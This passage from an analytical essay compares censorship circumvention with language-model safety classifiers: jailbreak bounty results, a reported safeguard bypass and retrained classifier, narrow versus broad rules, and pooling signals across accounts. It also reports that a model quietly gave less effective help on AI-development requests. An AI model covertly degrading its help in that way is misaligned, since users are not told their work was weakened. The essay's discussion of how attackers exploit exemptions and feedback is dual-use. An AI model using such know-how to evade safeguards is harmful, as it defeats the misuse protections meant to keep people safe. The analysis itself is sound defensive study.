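| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system may be the best of the four, but its rate is based on a single discovery. Even if it were no better than the two-stage version, and discoveries came at random, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. The programme's questions and rewards also changed over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

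A classifier's record against one group of opponents is also a limited guide to how well it will do against a stronger group. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on all the questions, for the two-stage version. More expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Public release is a harder test. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do everything the technique had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and announced on June 30 that the model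 would return. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic responded in less than three weeks, whereas China took 14 months to counter the redesigned Shadowsocks servers. One reason is probably that Anthropic received the Amazon researchers' report, while a censor usually hears nothing from the people it fails to block. But the 99% figure measures success against a technique Anthropic had already studied. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the attacker had moved first, so the figure is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle the next technique. Anthropic thinks making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

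### Whether specific rules break first

The decision tree that Wails and colleagues tuned to match obfs4 failed completely once they altered the protocol. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off between precision and robustness with one of Fable 5's safeguards. At launch, the model could quietly give less effective help with requests related to developing advanced language models. The software developer Simon Willison reported on June 11 that, after an outcry, the company was making this safeguard visible and would send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

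*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it chose invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards would be easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. This supports the lesson from encrypted traffic and adds a condition. A narrow rule can last as long as opponents cannot tell when it has acted, and a censor that blocks connections outright can rarely hide that it has done so.

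Anthropic also makes some of its classifiers' rules deliberately broad, so they block a band of requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band a safety margin. A technique that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests in this band rather than the dangerous ones beyond it. A broad rule therefore fails more gradually than a narrow one, but it produces more false positives from the start.

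Better training can reduce how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, two months later, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the system switched to a weaker model on biology questions about 85% less often. The new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those with both medical and military uses.

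Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable than Fable 5, but the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A better classifier can therefore improve both precision and robustness.

Detailed exemptions can create a different weakness because opponents can use them as cover, as evaders did with those in China's 2021 rules. Anthropic acknowledges that people who mean harm know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Its tests of the new biology classifier can't show how well the narrower boundary will hold against people trying to cross it.

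### Pooling weak evidence

Wails and colleagues found that a censor could recover most of its lost precision by judging a server on many flows. The same arithmetic applies to a company that judges accounts by many conversations. With the rates that Zhang and colleagues report for self-assessment, the bound for a one-in-a-million chance of error gives

m ≥ 29.02 / (0.78 − 0.01)² ≈ 49

Under the assumptions of that bound, 49 conversations would be enough to tell an account used only for harm from an entirely harmless one. Few real accounts are that uniform. Someone who misuses a language model may also use it for ordinary work, whereas an obfs4 bridge carries almost nothing but obfs4 traffic. A company also can't always wait for 49 conversations, because a single answer may be enough to cause the harm.

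The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for people, because a security consultant or biologist will repeatedly trigger the same false positives.

Anthropic still sees value in looking across requests. The blog rud.is (2026) reports that the company, citing detection across requests, is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it has also begun a public trial of a system for business customers who do not let it retain their conversations. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Wails and colleagues needed only a small count for each server, but a company that keeps conversations to review later holds far more sensitive information.

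Companies also ban accounts, much as censors block servers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the company combines signals from several conversations, because it can ban accounts for several kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and one conversation may sometimes be enough for a ban.

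### Where the comparison fails

Circumvention developers have a freedom that most attackers lack, because they write the software at both ends of the connection and the traffic in between doesn't have to mean anything to a person. By contrast, a spam message has to persuade a reader, malware has to keep working, and a request to a language model has to stay clear enough for the model to give a useful answer.

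Cunningham and colleagues measured how much an attacker can lose by meeting this requirement. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly in plain form, but only 49% and 32% under two kinds of disguise. By contrast, a disguise that Wu and colleagues devised for fully encrypted traffic lengthened packets by at most about 18%. Attackers in other fields therefore probably lose more by disguising themselves than the circumvention record suggests. But the gap between 49% and 32% worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

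Attackers also get more feedback in some fields than in others. A user notices a blocked connection at once, but intrusion detectors do not answer queries from outsiders, and a spam filter can move a message to a junk folder without telling the sender. Feedback from language-model safeguards varies. Users can see when Fable 5 hands their request to another model, but they may learn nothing from the offline monitoring that Anthropic lists among its other layers of defence. Attackers who get little or delayed feedback will probably adapt more slowly than the makers of circumvention tools did.

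A state can also impose its mistakes on people who have no alternative, as Iran did when it kept most of the country offline for nearly three months. A company's customers can complain and leave. Only two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would make its hidden safeguard visible, and it gave users ways to report mistaken flags. But biologists still faced a broad block after the launch. Commercial pressure limits false positives, but a company may still accept many of them if it is worried enough about missing a harmful request.

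The largest difference is the harm a miss can do. A censor that misses one connection to a proxy will usually get many more chances to find the server, but a filter on a language model may have only one chance to stop a dangerous request. Anthropic blocked almost all biology at first because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

The inequality used earlier for censors shows how this changes the decision. If both kinds of error were equally bad, a test with a 78% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would break even at 78 harmless requests for each harmful one. If missing a harmful request were 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing every flagged request would be worthwhile with up to 78,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Precision would then be about 0.1%, which would seem far too low in almost any other setting.

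Few of a classifier's misses do severe harm. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, a jailbreak's score depends partly on how far the result goes beyond the tools attackers already have. One of the scale's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, would count as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.
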